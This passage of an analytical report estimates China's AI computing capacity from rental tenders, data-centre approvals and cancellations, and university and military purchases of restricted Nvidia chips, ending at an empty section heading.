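A rental gives the latest date by which the capacity must exist, because the service has to run when the rental period starts, but the machines may be years old. This differs from a server purchase, which gives the earliest possible date because servers can't be switched on before they arrive.

The Qinghai rental will probably add new machines. Its delivery term gives the winner 100 days from signing, which is long enough to buy servers and install them in a finished building. If China Unicom keeps to the legal intervals, it would sign by early September and the cluster would run by mid-December 2026.

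The regional government of Guangxi, in southern China, allows much less time. The draft tender that Guangxi Guoli Tendering published for the region's information centre has three lots, with delivery terms of 30, 10 and 5 working days. The five-day lot is for training a public AI model over at most three months. Bidders must set up the complete system in advance, and the buyer may test it online and inspect the machine room before confirming the winner. Only a supplier with running machines could pass, so this lot is evidence of capacity that already exists.

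The ten-day lot probably also describes existing machines. It lists 13 AI servers of five types, some with Arm processors and others with C86, a mixture that would be unlikely in a new cluster. Their combined speed is 35.2 PFLOPS, almost exactly the required 35. The most likely explanation is that the servers are already in a government cloud and the region needs a new contract for them.

The 30-day lot is closer to a purchase because the supplier has to install ten servers in a machine room that the region chooses. The contract can therefore be used to date the installation, even if the servers come from another site.

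### China Telecom's "Token factory" in Ningxia

The largest case is a spring 2026 tender by China Telecom's branch in Ningxia, a small region in north-western China. AI companies bill customers by the token, the smallest piece of text, image or sound that an AI model processes, often a short word or part of a longer one. According to United Daily News's *陸企經營算力設Token工廠 百度、阿里也加速卡位*, the term "token factory" comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who compared an AI cluster to a factory that takes in electricity and data and turns out tokens.

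China Telecom asked for "token generation capacity services" (Token生成能力服务) for 60 months. It was buying the use of systems that can produce tokens, which the suppliers would own and run. *齊推Token算力服務套餐，電訊三寶逆市造好，仍屬避險佳選可以點揀？* (2026), from the Hong Kong financial news site etnet, gives the estimated value as 16.451 billion yuan before tax and 17.438 billion with tax. The difference is 6%, China's value-added tax rate for services, whereas equipment is taxed at 13%. Press accounts don't give the number of tokens, cards or PFLOPS.

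The branch divided the work into 11 packages, and one bidder could win shares in all of them. By 18 May it had published only five of them, so much of the 17.4 billion was still a plan.

United Daily News's *寧夏電信發布「Token工廠」68億採購專案 網路大廠加速卡位* reports that China Telecom extended the delivery term from 10 days to 30. Only companies with machines already running and free could have met the 10-day term, while a company with a powered hall and servers on the way could meet the 30-day one. China Telecom probably made the change because too few bidders could meet the original term, which would mean that idle, ready capacity was scarce in spring 2026. However, a complaint from a single large bidder could also have led to the extension.

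The candidate notice for the first package, published on 10 May, listed seven companies. They included Teamsun (华胜天成), an established IT services company; Hubei Big Data Group, which belongs to a local government; and Qingxin Zhisuan (清芯智算), a newer computing company. Six bid between 99.2% and 99.8%, and Beijing Chuangshiyun (北京創世雲) bid 97%. These are almost certainly percentages of the price ceiling.

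The rules gave bidders little reason to start a price war, although United Daily News sees the first signs of one in that lower bid. China Telecom expected to choose six winners for each package, with shares falling only from 18% for the first to 15% for the sixth. Nearly every candidate would therefore win, and a lower price could gain a few percentage points at most. Chuangshiyun bid the lowest price but ranked only fifth. The narrow price range helps in estimating size, because the ceiling is almost the same as the price.

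China Telecom then tendered the second package again. None of the press accounts gives the reason. The usual reason is that fewer than three valid bids arrived, and a package meant for six winners needs more bidders than that. The original ten-day term may also have kept some companies away. United Daily News puts the size of the "two packages" in the new notice at 1.5 billion yuan. Eleven equal packages would average 1.59 billion, so the figure may be for each of the two packages.

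On 4 June, Securities Times's *“高质量Token服务特别研究组”即将成立* (2026) reported that Dongfang Guoxin (东方国信), a listed software company, had won 15% of the first package. Even if the award letter was sent only that day, a contract within 30 days and delivery within another 30 would have the service running by early August 2026, unless China Telecom orders in stages. The second package is probably about a month behind.

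### From a price to a number of cards

The price of a rental can stand in for its size if other tenders show what a unit of computing power costs per month:

- Price per PFLOPS per month = total price ÷ months ÷ PFLOPS.
- Price per card per month = total price ÷ months ÷ cards.
- Implied cards = total price ÷ months ÷ price per card per month.

PFLOPS figures must be in the same format before they can be compared. Some chips can skip the zeros in a calculation, and their makers advertise a "sparse" speed that is twice the ordinary "dense" speed but that real programs rarely reach. The Qinghai tender and Guangxi's second lot use dense figures, while Guangxi's other two lots use sparse ones. Guangxi's first lot, listed at 354 PFLOPS, therefore has 177 dense PFLOPS, or about 180 H100-equivalents. Treating the listed figure as dense would double that estimate.

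| Tender | Dense PFLOPS (FP16) | Term | Budget, yuan | Yuan per dense PFLOPS per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qinghai, China Unicom | 4,608 | 60 months | 1.758bn | 6,360 |
| Guangxi, lot 1 | 177 | 36 months | 41.94m | 6,580 |
| Guangxi, lot 2 | 35 | 36 months | 15.22m | 12,080 |
| Guangxi, lot 3 | 720 on average | Up to 3 months | 14.8m | 6,850 |

Three of the four prices lie within 8% of each other, although the contracts differ greatly in size and length, probably because of the chips they require. Guangxi's first lot requires cards with at least 180 gigabytes of memory, 4.5 sparse PFLOPS and links of 1,800 gigabytes per second, which are the figures for Nvidia's B200. The third lot's minimums of 80 gigabytes, 1.978 sparse PFLOPS and 900 gigabytes per second fit the H100. In Qinghai each node must reach 18 dense PFLOPS. If a node is an ordinary eight-card server, each card must reach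 2.25 dense PFLOPS, which is the speed of a B200.

The price per card supports the same conclusion. The Qinghai cluster would have 2,048 cards at about 14,300 yuan a month each, and Guangxi's first lot has 80 at about 14,600. This is strong but not conclusive evidence, because a "node" in Qinghai could still be a larger group of Chinese cards. Guangxi's second lot costs more per PFLOPS partly because its Chinese cards are slower, at 0.17 to 0.38 PFLOPS each, and partly because it includes many switches, storage devices and ordinary servers.

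The Ningxia tender comes to about 291 million yuan a month with tax. Dividing that by the monthly price of each kind of card gives very different quantities:

| Chip the suppliers might use | Yuan per card per month | Implied cards | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910B or similar | 4,070 | 71,500 | 24,300 | 49 MW |
| Nvidia H100 | 6,780 | 42,900 | 42,900 | 54 MW |
| Nvidia B200 | 14,300 | 20,300 | 46,200 | 36 MW |

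The first row takes its price from Guangxi's second lot, treating all 104 cards as similar to the 910B. The card count varies by a factor of more than three, but the estimated power ranges only from 36 to 54 megawatts. The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported in September 2026 that companies with data centres in Ningxia had a combined peak load of 467 megawatts. The whole tender would use about a tenth of that. This shows only that the estimate is plausible, because suppliers could also produce tokens elsewhere and send them over the network.

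All the quantities in the table are probably too high, because a token price also covers models and software, and suppliers hope for a larger profit than on plain rental. United Daily News reports that the investment bank CICC puts the theoretical gross margin of a token factory with its own computing equipment at around 60%. The lower end of the range, around 24,000 H100-equivalents, is therefore the safer figure for the full 11 packages.

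The same arithmetic explains how a supplier could have met a ten-day deadline. Dongfang Guoxin's 15% share of an average package is worth about 4 million yuan a month, enough to rent about 280 B200s or 970 cards of the 910B class. Depending on the chip, that is 35 to 122 servers, and a medium-sized operator could have that many idle.

### Counting the same servers more than once

In Qinghai, China Unicom is renting the cluster for an unnamed company (某公司). The same 2,048 cards could therefore be counted three times, in the supplier's purchase of the servers, China Unicom's tender and China Unicom's contract with its customer, for a total of 6,144. Adding the money would also be misleading, because the budget comes to about 860,000 yuan a card over five years and probably covers electricity, space and staff as well as hardware.

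Carriers also sell access to the computing power they rent or build. In May 2026 China Telecom began offering token plans to the public, from 9.9 yuan a month for 10 million tokens up to 299.9 yuan for 150 million in the plans for developers and small firms (TechNode's *China Telecom launches trial AI token subscription plans* (2026)). These plans add no capacity. At the 299.9-yuan plan's rate of about 2 yuan per million tokens, the company would have to sell almost 5 trillion tokens a day to cover the full Ningxia tender. That is a large but not implausible amount, since Xinhua's *China races to industrialize computing power with token factory, consumer token plans* (2026) puts China's total use at more than 140 trillion a day in March.

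Joint projects can also be counted more than once. In April, etnet reported that China Telecom and Alibaba Cloud had opened a cluster of 10,000 Alibaba-designed Zhenwu cards in Shaoguan, Guangdong province. China Telecom also rents out those cards by the hour through its online "computing supermarket". The same cluster could therefore be counted as Alibaba's capacity, as China Telecom's and as that of a customer who rents part of it.

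The safest rule is to count each machine once, in the building where its owner first installs it, and to treat later contracts as transfers of its use. The total therefore includes purchases and excludes resale. It includes a rental only if the supplier doesn't have to publish its purchases and the delivery term or specification suggests that the machines are new. Dates also help, because a rental can duplicate a purchase only if the purchased servers arrived before the service began.

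Under this rule the Qinghai cluster provisionally counts as about 4,650 H100-equivalents. Guangxi's second and third lots don't count as new capacity, and its first is too small to matter much. Ningxia needs a separate line because the candidates include both private companies and a state-owned group whose server purchases may already be in the record. Its first package can't overlap with the carriers' autumn tenders, because the servers in those tenders would arrive months later. But adding the highest Ningxia estimate to the 55,800 H100-equivalents in those tenders would raise the total by more than 80%, and an unknown part of the increase would be machines that were already in other buyers' published tenders or had been running for years.

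### What rentals reveal about private data centres

Rental tenders provide some of the information about private firms' servers that is missing from the public record. The Ningxia candidates must have had, or expected to have, servers that had not appeared in any public notice. China Unicom required bidders to have completed or signed at least one rental contract of 100 million yuan since the start of 2023, which also suggests that several such suppliers exist.

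The Guangxi draft is more specific. For the five-day lot, the supplier's network connection must be in or near a national computing hub, such as the Beijing area, Guizhou or Ningxia. The job would need roughly 730 H100s if it ran evenly for three months. The region presumably wrote that specification because it knew of suppliers who could meet it. US export controls cover both the H100 and the B200, so the draft is evidence that Chinese operators hold banned Nvidia chips. Operators can rent these chips out more easily than a public buyer could purchase them, and universities rent Nvidia servers too. The draft is weaker evidence than an award would be, since it records what the buyer wants and the region could still change it.

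Rentals between private companies usually become public only if one side is listed on a stock exchange. Yicai's *China's Hec Tech Jumps After Landing Another Computing Services Deal* (2026) reports that HEC Technology, an electronics and materials company, signed a computing-services contract worth up to 15 billion yuan in July, its third above 10 billion yuan in two months. Its computing subsidiary, set up in April, will buy and install servers to the customer's specification. The rental contract comes before the server purchase, which HEC can make without a public tender, so the announcement may be the only dated evidence of the new capacity.

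The size of a rental worth up to 15 billion yuan can't be worked out from the price alone, because it also depends on the length of the rental. At the Qinghai price per card, 15 billion yuan would rent about 17,500 cards for five years or 29,100 for three. The customer may also order less than the maximum and so need fewer servers.

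## Local data-centre projects: planned, tendered and cancelled

HEC Technology's rental contract became public because HEC is listed on a stock exchange. Local data-centre projects become public earlier, because developers have to register them with the local government before building. The approval documents give the location, the investment and often the computing capacity, sometimes a year or more before anyone tenders for servers. They also cover private companies, which are mostly missing from the tender record. But developers build much of the approved capacity years late or not at all.

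### The Nvidia chips planned for Xinjiang and Qinghai

In July 2025, Bloomberg published the best-known study of such documents, based on investment approvals, tenders and company filings for data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, two thinly populated regions of western China. It found 39 planned data centres that were together expected to use more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Decoder. US export controls barred the sale of both models to China. The number of projects is a little uncertain, since PurePC's *Chiny obchodzą amerykańskie sankcje* gives 36 and Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* gives about 30.

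The plans came to about 115,000 H100-equivalents whatever the mix of H100s and H200s, because the two chips have the same peak speed. That is twice the total of the carriers' three autumn 2026 tenders. The servers would need about 144 megawatts.

About 70% of the planned computing power was to go into one government-backed compound in Yiwu, a desert county in eastern Xinjiang. 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* converts this share into 80,500 chips and spreads the rest over "38" other projects. The chip count is reasonable, but the compound probably houses many of the 39 projects, because 19 companies had moved in by July 2026.

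Nyocor, an energy company from Tianjin, is the only developer named in the summaries. It planned 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s, starting with 250 servers (2,000 chips) that it would lease to Infinigence AI, a company that sells computing power. A capacity estimate that counted the whole plan while Nyocor was still working on the first phase would overstate the site by a factor of 2.5.

The approvals date from the fourth quarter of 2024. By June 2025, at least seven of the 39 projects were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*.

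The developers probably could not get the chips. Invezz's *China's AI gamble* (2025) reports that US officials estimate there are about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips in China, and the plans called for more than four times that number. The estimate may be too low, since 3DTested credits the AI company DeepSeek alone with 10,000 H100s. But even 100,000 chips nationwide would not have been enough for these two regions.

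Nvidia replied that it doesn't support or repair smuggled products, and that building data centres from them makes no technical or commercial sense. The company has an interest in playing down smuggling, and Jeffrey Kessler, a US Commerce Department official, treated smuggling as an established fact. Nvidia's argument is also weaker for small clusters. Guangxi's draft tender for cloud services assumed that suppliers already had machines of the H100 and B200 class to rent out. The argument is much stronger for a compound with 80,000 chips, because parts would fail constantly and operators would have to get replacements through smugglers.

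The cost is another reason for doubt. In 2023 China Telecom paid about 2.5 million yuan for each server in its I series, which probably used Nvidia chips. At that price, 115,000 chips in eight-card servers would cost about 36 billion yuan. A Reuters review of government procurement documents, carried by Malay Mail (2025), found 12.4 billion yuan of state investment in computing centres nationwide in roughly the first half of 2025, most of it in Xinjiang. Private investment could have covered the difference without appearing in any tender, but the gap is large.

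### What an approval proves

Most private data-centre projects in China need only a filing (备案). The company tells the local planning office the project's name, location, scale and total investment, and declares that the project complies with industrial policy. The office records this but has no duty to check whether the company has the money, customers or chips.

Developers have good reasons to file large plans. According to PurePC, the local government in Yiwu offered free electricity worth up to 20% of a project's energy costs and financial support for up to five years. If the benefits grow with the planned size, or if land and cheap power go to whoever files first, filing a large plan costs a developer little money and could be profitable.

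Local officials also benefit from large filings, which add to the investment they can report and fit Eastern Data, Western Computing, the national policy of moving computing to the energy-rich west. Invezz reports that some analysts think many of the Xinjiang projects were meant more to show support for Beijing's AI goals than to provide computing. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments tend to build without considering demand because they expect the state to be the customer.

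Signing ceremonies are weak evidence for the same reasons. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* reports that the region signed 12 computing projects worth 186.46 billion yuan on one Saturday. If all the money went on servers, it would buy about 327,000 cards at the carriers' autumn price of about 570,000 yuan a card, nearly three times the number in the autumn tenders. The actual number will be lower because the money also has to pay for buildings and power, and some of the projects may never start.

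A developer can also name a chip model without having any chips. Its application needs an investment figure and an estimate of electricity use, both of which depend on the servers. Developers may base these figures on the H100 server because its price and power draw are well known. This is a guess about their motives, but it fits The Decoder's summary, according to which the project documents give no source for the chips and Bloomberg found no direct evidence of centralised purchasing. Asia Business Daily used "Secures" in its headline, although the article questions whether China can get the chips.

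An award notice is stronger evidence than a project filing because a winner who can't deliver risks penalties, while a developer who abandons a filed project usually loses little. The buyer also has a budget, the winner has a price and a deadline, and a contract should soon follow. But an award for computing services, which some of the seven Xinjiang projects had won, is evidence that the supplier has a customer and doesn't prove that it already has the servers.

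### What Yiwu has built since

The Yiwu compound exists and is running at about a third of its planned capacity. *三张“金名片” 渝疆协作“新支点”①丨16.2毫秒的跨越 “疆算入渝”打通算力大动脉* (2026), published by Chongqing's official news site, Hualong Net, reported on 30 November 2026 that 21,500 of the planned 60,000 PFLOPS were in operation. All 80,500 H100s in the 2024 plans would have supplied about 80,000 PFLOPS at FP16, so the running capacity is about 27% of that.

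Growth has been slower than local officials expected. In July 2026 the policy outlet China Development and Reform, in *戈壁荒滩上的“AI粮仓”* (2026), reported that the compound was running more than 20,000 PFLOPS and forecast more than 40,000 by the end of the year. By November it had added at most 1,500. To meet the forecast it would have to add another 18,500 in December, which is very unlikely unless the November figure was out of date.

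It's also unclear how PFLOPS are measured here. China Development and Reform calculates that 10,000 PFLOPS uses about 35 million kilowatt-hours a year at full load, which is 4 megawatts, but it also says a one-gigawatt base would support 570,000 to 680,000 PFLOPS, or 15 to 18 megawatts per 10,000 PFLOPS. The larger figure fits H100s at their dense FP16 speed, with cooling included, while the smaller one fits newer chips whose makers quote sparse speeds. Yiwu's 21,500 PFLOPS could therefore draw anywhere from 9 to 38 megawatts. It would equal about 21,700 H100s if the figure is dense FP16, or half as many if it is sparse.

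No published document identifies most of the chips, and satellite images can confirm the buildings but not the chips inside. Hualong Net describes a first batch of 2,048 Chinese-made cards in 128 servers, which began running in June 2025. If the cards are as fast as Huawei's 910B, they equal about 700 H100s, a small part of the total. China Development and Reform calls this the first large cluster of Chinese chips in Xinjiang for industry use. Much of the rest may therefore be Nvidia hardware, including models that Nvidia could once sell legally in China. But Yiwu trains cluster technicians together with Huawei, which suggests that some of the machines use Ascend chips.

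The 128 servers are also unusual in holding 16 cards each instead of eight. Alibaba Cloud supplies Chinese-made servers for the project, so the cards are probably Alibaba's own. An analyst who knew only the number of servers and assumed eight cards in each would have estimated half the true number of cards.

The same project shows how hard it is to tell from ceremonies when a data centre was built. It is a joint computing centre of China Mobile and Alibaba Cloud, meant to serve users in Chongqing, more than 2,000 kilometres away.

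| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The National Data Administration assigns the Chongqing link to the two regions |
| April 2025 | Both regional governments, China Mobile and Alibaba Cloud sign an agreement |
| June 2025 | The first 2,048 cards start running |
| December 2025 | Officials lay the foundation stone of the joint computing centre |
| 9 September 2026 | The partners hold a ceremony for the start of construction |
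| October 2026 | The candidate stage of the tender ends, and construction begins in earnest |

The entries come from Hualong Net and China Development and Reform. Securities Times reported the September ceremony marking the start of construction on the day it took place, in *“疆算入渝”算力交付暨中国移动—阿里云智算中心项目在新疆哈密开工*. The foundation stone was laid about ten months before construction started. The tender result is a better date to use for the start, because the contractor and price are settled by then. The first cards were running before either ceremony, probably in an existing building, so the construction date applies only to capacity added later.

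Chongqing's totals partly overlap with Xinjiang's, so adding them together would count some machines twice. Under its *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026), the city government aims to have 100,000 PFLOPS of AI computing available by 2027, including capacity outside the city, and wants a cluster of 10,000 cards at its base in Yiwu, Xinjiang.

Another park in Xinjiang, at Tuoli in Tacheng prefecture, is further from its planned capacity. Wei Youde (2026), in *陸18間央企聯合投資新疆7792億 項目包含「算力」設備領域*, reported in March 2026 that it had 12,500 PFLOPS in place, against 75,000 in its filings. Wei also reported that the Karamay computing park had more than 20,000 PFLOPS at the end of 2025. Tuoli, Karamay and Yiwu together have about 54,000 PFLOPS, less than half of what the 39 projects of late 2024 were supposed to add in Xinjiang and Qinghai.

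### Cancelled and idle projects

Reuters produced the best count of cancellations, from the same review of procurement documents. Local governments and state companies cancelled 11 projects related to computing centres in 2023 and over 100 in the 18 months to mid-2025. More cancellations were to be expected, because state investment in such centres rose tenfold, from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. The annual rate of cancellations rose about sixfold, to nearly 70, more slowly than spending.

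Reuters also didn't publish the total number of projects, so a cancellation rate can't be calculated from its count. Some of the cancellations may be failed tenders that the buyer later repeated. The spending total probably leaves out the carriers' national orders, because China Mobile's May 2024 tender alone cost 19.1 billion yuan.

Private developers who abandon a project usually have no reason to announce it, so the recorded number of cancellations is a minimum. Often the clearest sign that a project has been abandoned is that no server tender follows.

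The most widely quoted figures on idle capacity come from a March 2025 article in MIT Technology Review. According to TechRadar's summary, *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*, developers announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and completed at least 150 by the end of 2024, and Chinese publications reported that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was idle. Four sources gave Reuters a similar estimate of 20% to 30% utilisation.

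Both estimates may come from the same talk within the industry, so they don't necessarily support each other, and neither is a measurement. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites a State Information Centre report that puts the use of private servers lower, at below 5%. But that figure is for ordinary processors, so it is not evidence about AI chips.

Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?* attributes the unused capacity to a rush to stockpile chips after the release of GPT-4 in 2023, followed by a fall in demand for training. Of the 144 companies that registered large language models in 2024, only about 10% were still investing in large-scale training, since most now adapted existing models such as DeepSeek's. The new centres were better suited to training, and many were far from users. The record may therefore give the correct opening date and size for a completed data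 centre that has done little useful work.

### A rough completion rate

Strider, a business intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American non-profit, made the most systematic list of Chinese AI data centres, which has 207 entries. Their report, *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), is often cited for a count of more than 250, but that number comes from an analyst at a consultancy linked to China's industry ministry and covers centres that developers had finished or begun building by mid-2024.

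Strider compiled the list by searching public Chinese sources for sites described as intelligent computing centres (智算中心) or supercomputing centres (超算中心), or as used for deep learning and similar work. It kept those that a Chinese organisation owned and had announced before March 2025. The list includes two centres abroad, in Indonesia and the Philippines, and some that opened as early as 2010, before today's kind of AI server existed.

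Strider classed 106 of the 207 sites as operational and 101 as announced. It counted a site as operational even if only the first phase had opened, and added the site's maximum planned computing power to the total. The list's headline total of 750 EFLOPS therefore reflects planned capacity, which Strider expects many of the sites to need five to ten years to reach. Strider also could not establish the number format for most sites.

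The list also misses many small projects. Its largest count for any region is 16 centres, so it can include at most 32 in Xinjiang and Qinghai combined, fewer than the 39 projects that their governments approved in one quarter. Strider probably counts a park like Yiwu as one or a few centres, while the governments approve each developer separately.

| Evidence | Planned | Achieved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
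| Projects across China announced in 2023–2024 | More than 500 | At least 150 complete by the end of 2024 | 30% |
| Strider's list, March 2025 | 207 centres | 106 at least partly open | 51% |
| Xinjiang and Qinghai approvals, June 2025 | 39 projects | At least 7 under construction or with a tender won | 18% |
| Tuoli park, March 2026 | 75,000 PFLOPS | 12,500 PFLOPS | 17% |
| Yiwu compound, November 2026 | 60,000 PFLOPS | 21,500 PFLOPS | 36% |

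A reasonable rule from these figures is that about a third of planned capacity is running two years after the announcement. Strider's 51% is higher because of how it treats part-open sites. The 18% for the 39 approvals is low partly because the projects were less than a year old. It counts projects that had started, so the share that had opened was even lower.

The 30% completion rate, based on 150 completed centres and 500 announced, is a crude estimate. The 500 projects include some from late 2024 that no developer could have finished by December, which lowers the rate. However, Sixth Tone dates the 500 announcements to the peak of the boom, from late 2023 to early 2024. If that is right, the total for both years was higher and the true rate lower. Some of the 150 completed centres may also have been announced before 2023. Strider's yearly figures have the same problem but give a rate in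 a similar range, 42%, based on 59 centres that opened in 2023 and 2024 and 82 announced in those years that had not yet opened.

The rate also depends on whether one counts projects or capacity. Developers tend to open large sites in phases, so a project can count as complete even if most of its servers have not been installed. The two Xinjiang parks are the better guide for estimating computing power, but they are a small sample from one region.

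If the more than 100 cancellations came from the same 500 or so projects, about a fifth of the projects were formally cancelled, and roughly half had neither opened nor been cancelled by the end of 2024. Some of that half were still under construction, and others had probably been abandoned without an announcement. Estimates of capacity should therefore exclude any project that has no server tender, award or construction contract two years after approval.

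### Demand in 2026

The shortage of customers has since eased sharply. In May 2026 a local official in Hami, the prefecture-level city that includes Yiwu, told Xinhua that companies had been visiting almost daily since March and that three clients were competing for one company's servers (*Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub*, 2026). An operator in Urumqi, the regional capital, reports using more than 90% of its computing power (*开局“十五五” 奋楫新征程·聚焦新疆算力产业①丨 算力起势*, Xinjiang Daily, 2026). That figure covers over 5,000 PFLOPS, of which the operator's own centre supplies only 1,021, so it partly reflects the use of machines owned by others.

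These statements come from people with something to sell, but they agree with the spring 2026 tender in Ningxia, where China Telecom seems to have struggled to find enough suppliers with idle servers. Construction has also continued quickly in some places. Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) puts Inner Mongolia's capacity at 363,000 PFLOPS in August 2026, nearly four times what it was less than two years earlier. United Daily News reported in *陸算力產業高速增長 賦能人工智能發展* that national AI computing power grew 146% in the year to September.

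The Yiwu compound remains unfinished despite demand, and added little between July and November 2026. Staffing and power now hold projects back. The Hami official said in May that some delivered servers weren't yet operational because the skilled staff to run them hadn't arrived. A direct line from wind and solar plants should cut Yiwu's electricity price to about 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour, but the plan was to build it between September 2026 and May 2027, so developers waiting for the cheaper power have a reason to delay until then.

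Approvals may have become better evidence that a project will be built. In 2025 the NDRC began a national review and tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March that year. According to Reuters, it wanted to require a purchase agreement for the computing power and a minimum utilisation rate, and it barred local governments from small computing projects. A developer who must have a customer before approval can't easily file a plan just to reserve land and power. The 39 projects from late 2024 came before the review, so their record is a poor guide to newer projects.

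Work on China Unicom's 16,000 PFLOPS computing project in Changji, near Urumqi, began in late May 2026. The project's manager told Xinjiang Daily that it would open in November and that Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI company Zhipu were interested in using it. The project suggests that China Unicom is building through local projects instead of national tenders. At dense FP16, its capacity would equal about 16,000 H100s, more than China Mobile's October supernode order. Until a server contract is awarded or there is evidence that the servers are running, a cautious estimate would count only about a third of this capacity, or perhaps half if those companies sign.

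## Purchases by universities and the armed forces

Purchase notices from Chinese universities and military units are for two, four or eight chips at a time, and they usually give a supplier, a price and a date. The project filings in Xinjiang and Qinghai, by contrast, listed 115,000 Nvidia chips and named no suppliers. Since the United States bans the export of most of these chips to China, journalists and researchers have collected the purchase notices to see how well the ban works. The notices also help establish when a chip became available in China, but they are nearly useless for measuring capacity.

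### What universities bought

In January 2024 Reuters reported on more than 100 tenders in which state bodies had bought Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. The United States had barred exports of both chips to China in September 2022. Reuters also found that dozens of purchases of the A800, a slower version Nvidia had made for China, took place after a further ban in October 2023. Tsinghua University in Beijing had bought about 80 A100s since the first ban, but most buyers bought only a few.

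A second Reuters study, in April 2024, covered fewer purchases and was stricter. Its reporters reviewed hundreds of tender documents and kept only those with an announced winner. It found that ten buyers, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the earthquake administration of Hubei province, had obtained newly banned chips inside servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte. Suppliers fulfilled the orders between 20 November 2023 and 28 February 2024, just after the wider ban. Reuters could not tell whether the suppliers were selling old stock.

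Later studies mostly focus on the H200, which has about three-quarters more memory than the H100. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 AI Chips Impact Chinese University Recruitment of Top Talent* (2025) draws on more than 100 tenders and academic papers. It reports that dozens of universities and institutes had bought or tried to buy H200s before Washington allowed any exports of the chip to China.

Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, from June 2026, is narrower. It found at least seven universities with military links that were seeking H200s, and more than 25 universities and labs that used or wanted older Nvidia chips, in records going back to 2011. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, helped to set the criteria for a military link. A university qualified if it:

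- belonged to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", seven universities that do research for the armed forces;
- was under US Commerce Department restrictions, mainly the Entity List, whose members can get controlled American goods only with a licence that is usually refused; or
- did joint research, ran joint programmes or transferred technology with the PLA or the defence industry.

Hosting campus visits or helping with military recruitment was not enough. Bloomberg could not establish whether any of the seven had obtained H200s, and it found no evidence of export violations or large orders.

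One of the seven had in fact signed contracts for them. Reuters' *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, published on 11 November 2026, uses 26 procurement and corporate records from that year. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, one of the Seven Sons, bought two H200s for its management school in October for 874,700 yuan. It had also signed five contracts in 2026 to rent computing power:

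- Two January contracts, for 441,700 and 441,000 yuan, each gave its cybersecurity school seven months' use of a server with eight H200s.
- The university also rented eight A100s and eight A800s.
- In April another of its institutes paid 375,000 yuan for computing services with at least 24 A100s, to simulate structures and fluids.

The university has been on the Entity List since 2001. The rule that has allowed some H200 exports to China since January 2026 excludes any transaction involving the university, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026).

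C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted at least 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes procured between July 2025 and mid-January 2026 (*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, 2026). They were worth 11.94 million yuan, or about 213,000 yuan each. C4ADS found that buyers often put Nvidia chips into large orders with many products and sellers, which makes the chips easy to miss.

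All these studies searched for restricted American chips, so they can't show what share of university computing those chips provide. They can also miss purchases that describe a chip without naming it. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *AI大模型GPU算力集群采购需求* requires at least eight graphics processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each and links of 900 gigabytes per second. Both the H200 and a version of the much slower H20 meet these requirements. A 2026 draft tender by Guangxi University of Chinese Medicine also specifies a speed of 1,979 trillion calculations per second, which the H20 can't reach.

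The Guangxi draft also excludes imported products. This rule probably applies to the complete server, and the suggested brands include Chinese ones, so a server assembled in China could qualify even if it contains a foreign chip. A researcher who skips every tender that excludes imports would miss such purchases.

### What the armed forces bought

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou's collection of 2,857 PLA award notices from 2023 and 2024 is the largest public set of its kind, and it was designed to identify suppliers. McFaul and colleagues, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), built it in three steps:

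1. They searched announcements of winning bids and of single-supplier purchases for a long list of Chinese AI terms.
2. They sorted the results twice, once with a second list of keywords applied to the project titles and once with a language model, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini.
3. Where the two methods disagreed, a person decided.

The model also extracted the winners, bidders and prices, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. After crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent organisations, they found 1,560 winners, of which only 338 won two or more contracts. The top 25 won 23% of the contracts.

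Part of early 2023 is missing from the collection, so the comparison covers May to December of both years. Between those periods, the number of notices rose by about 20%, from 1,039 to 1,249, although the CSET brief gives the increase as 16%. Their value rose by 12.5% to $183.2 million.

None of this can be converted into an amount of computing power, because much of it is for drones and other equipment. The keyword list includes "server" and "data", so a notice for ordinary machines could be included if the language model or the reviewer marked it as relevant. The researchers excluded medical projects, although the PLA's clearest request for H200s so far came from its Air Force Medical University, which tendered for eight in August 2025.

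If the PLA had spent the whole stated value of these contracts, about 3.8 billion yuan, on AI servers at China Mobile's 2024 price of 299,000 yuan a card, it would have bought about 13,000 cards, a fifth of China Mobile's order that May. The real number must be much smaller, because most of the contracts were for other things. This upper limit doesn't cover classified purchases.

Requests for bids give more technical detail than awards but record only what a unit wanted. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, used thousands of requests from the same two years to study the PLA's plans for command and surveillance systems. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026), found hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware from 2023 to 2026, but write that their documents don't allow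 them to assess the scale of its use. Their examples include a PLA laboratory's request for 16 H100s in May 2025 and another request two months later for a server with H20s.

One request from July 2024 was for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer whose operator could also supply A100 or older V100 graphics processors. A core-hour is one processor core working for an hour, so the job would occupy about 1,140 cores for a year. Fewer than 20 servers like those Beijing's sports bureau ordered would together have that many cores. The request doesn't include enough information to work out the number of graphics processors.

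### Who sells the chips and when they become available

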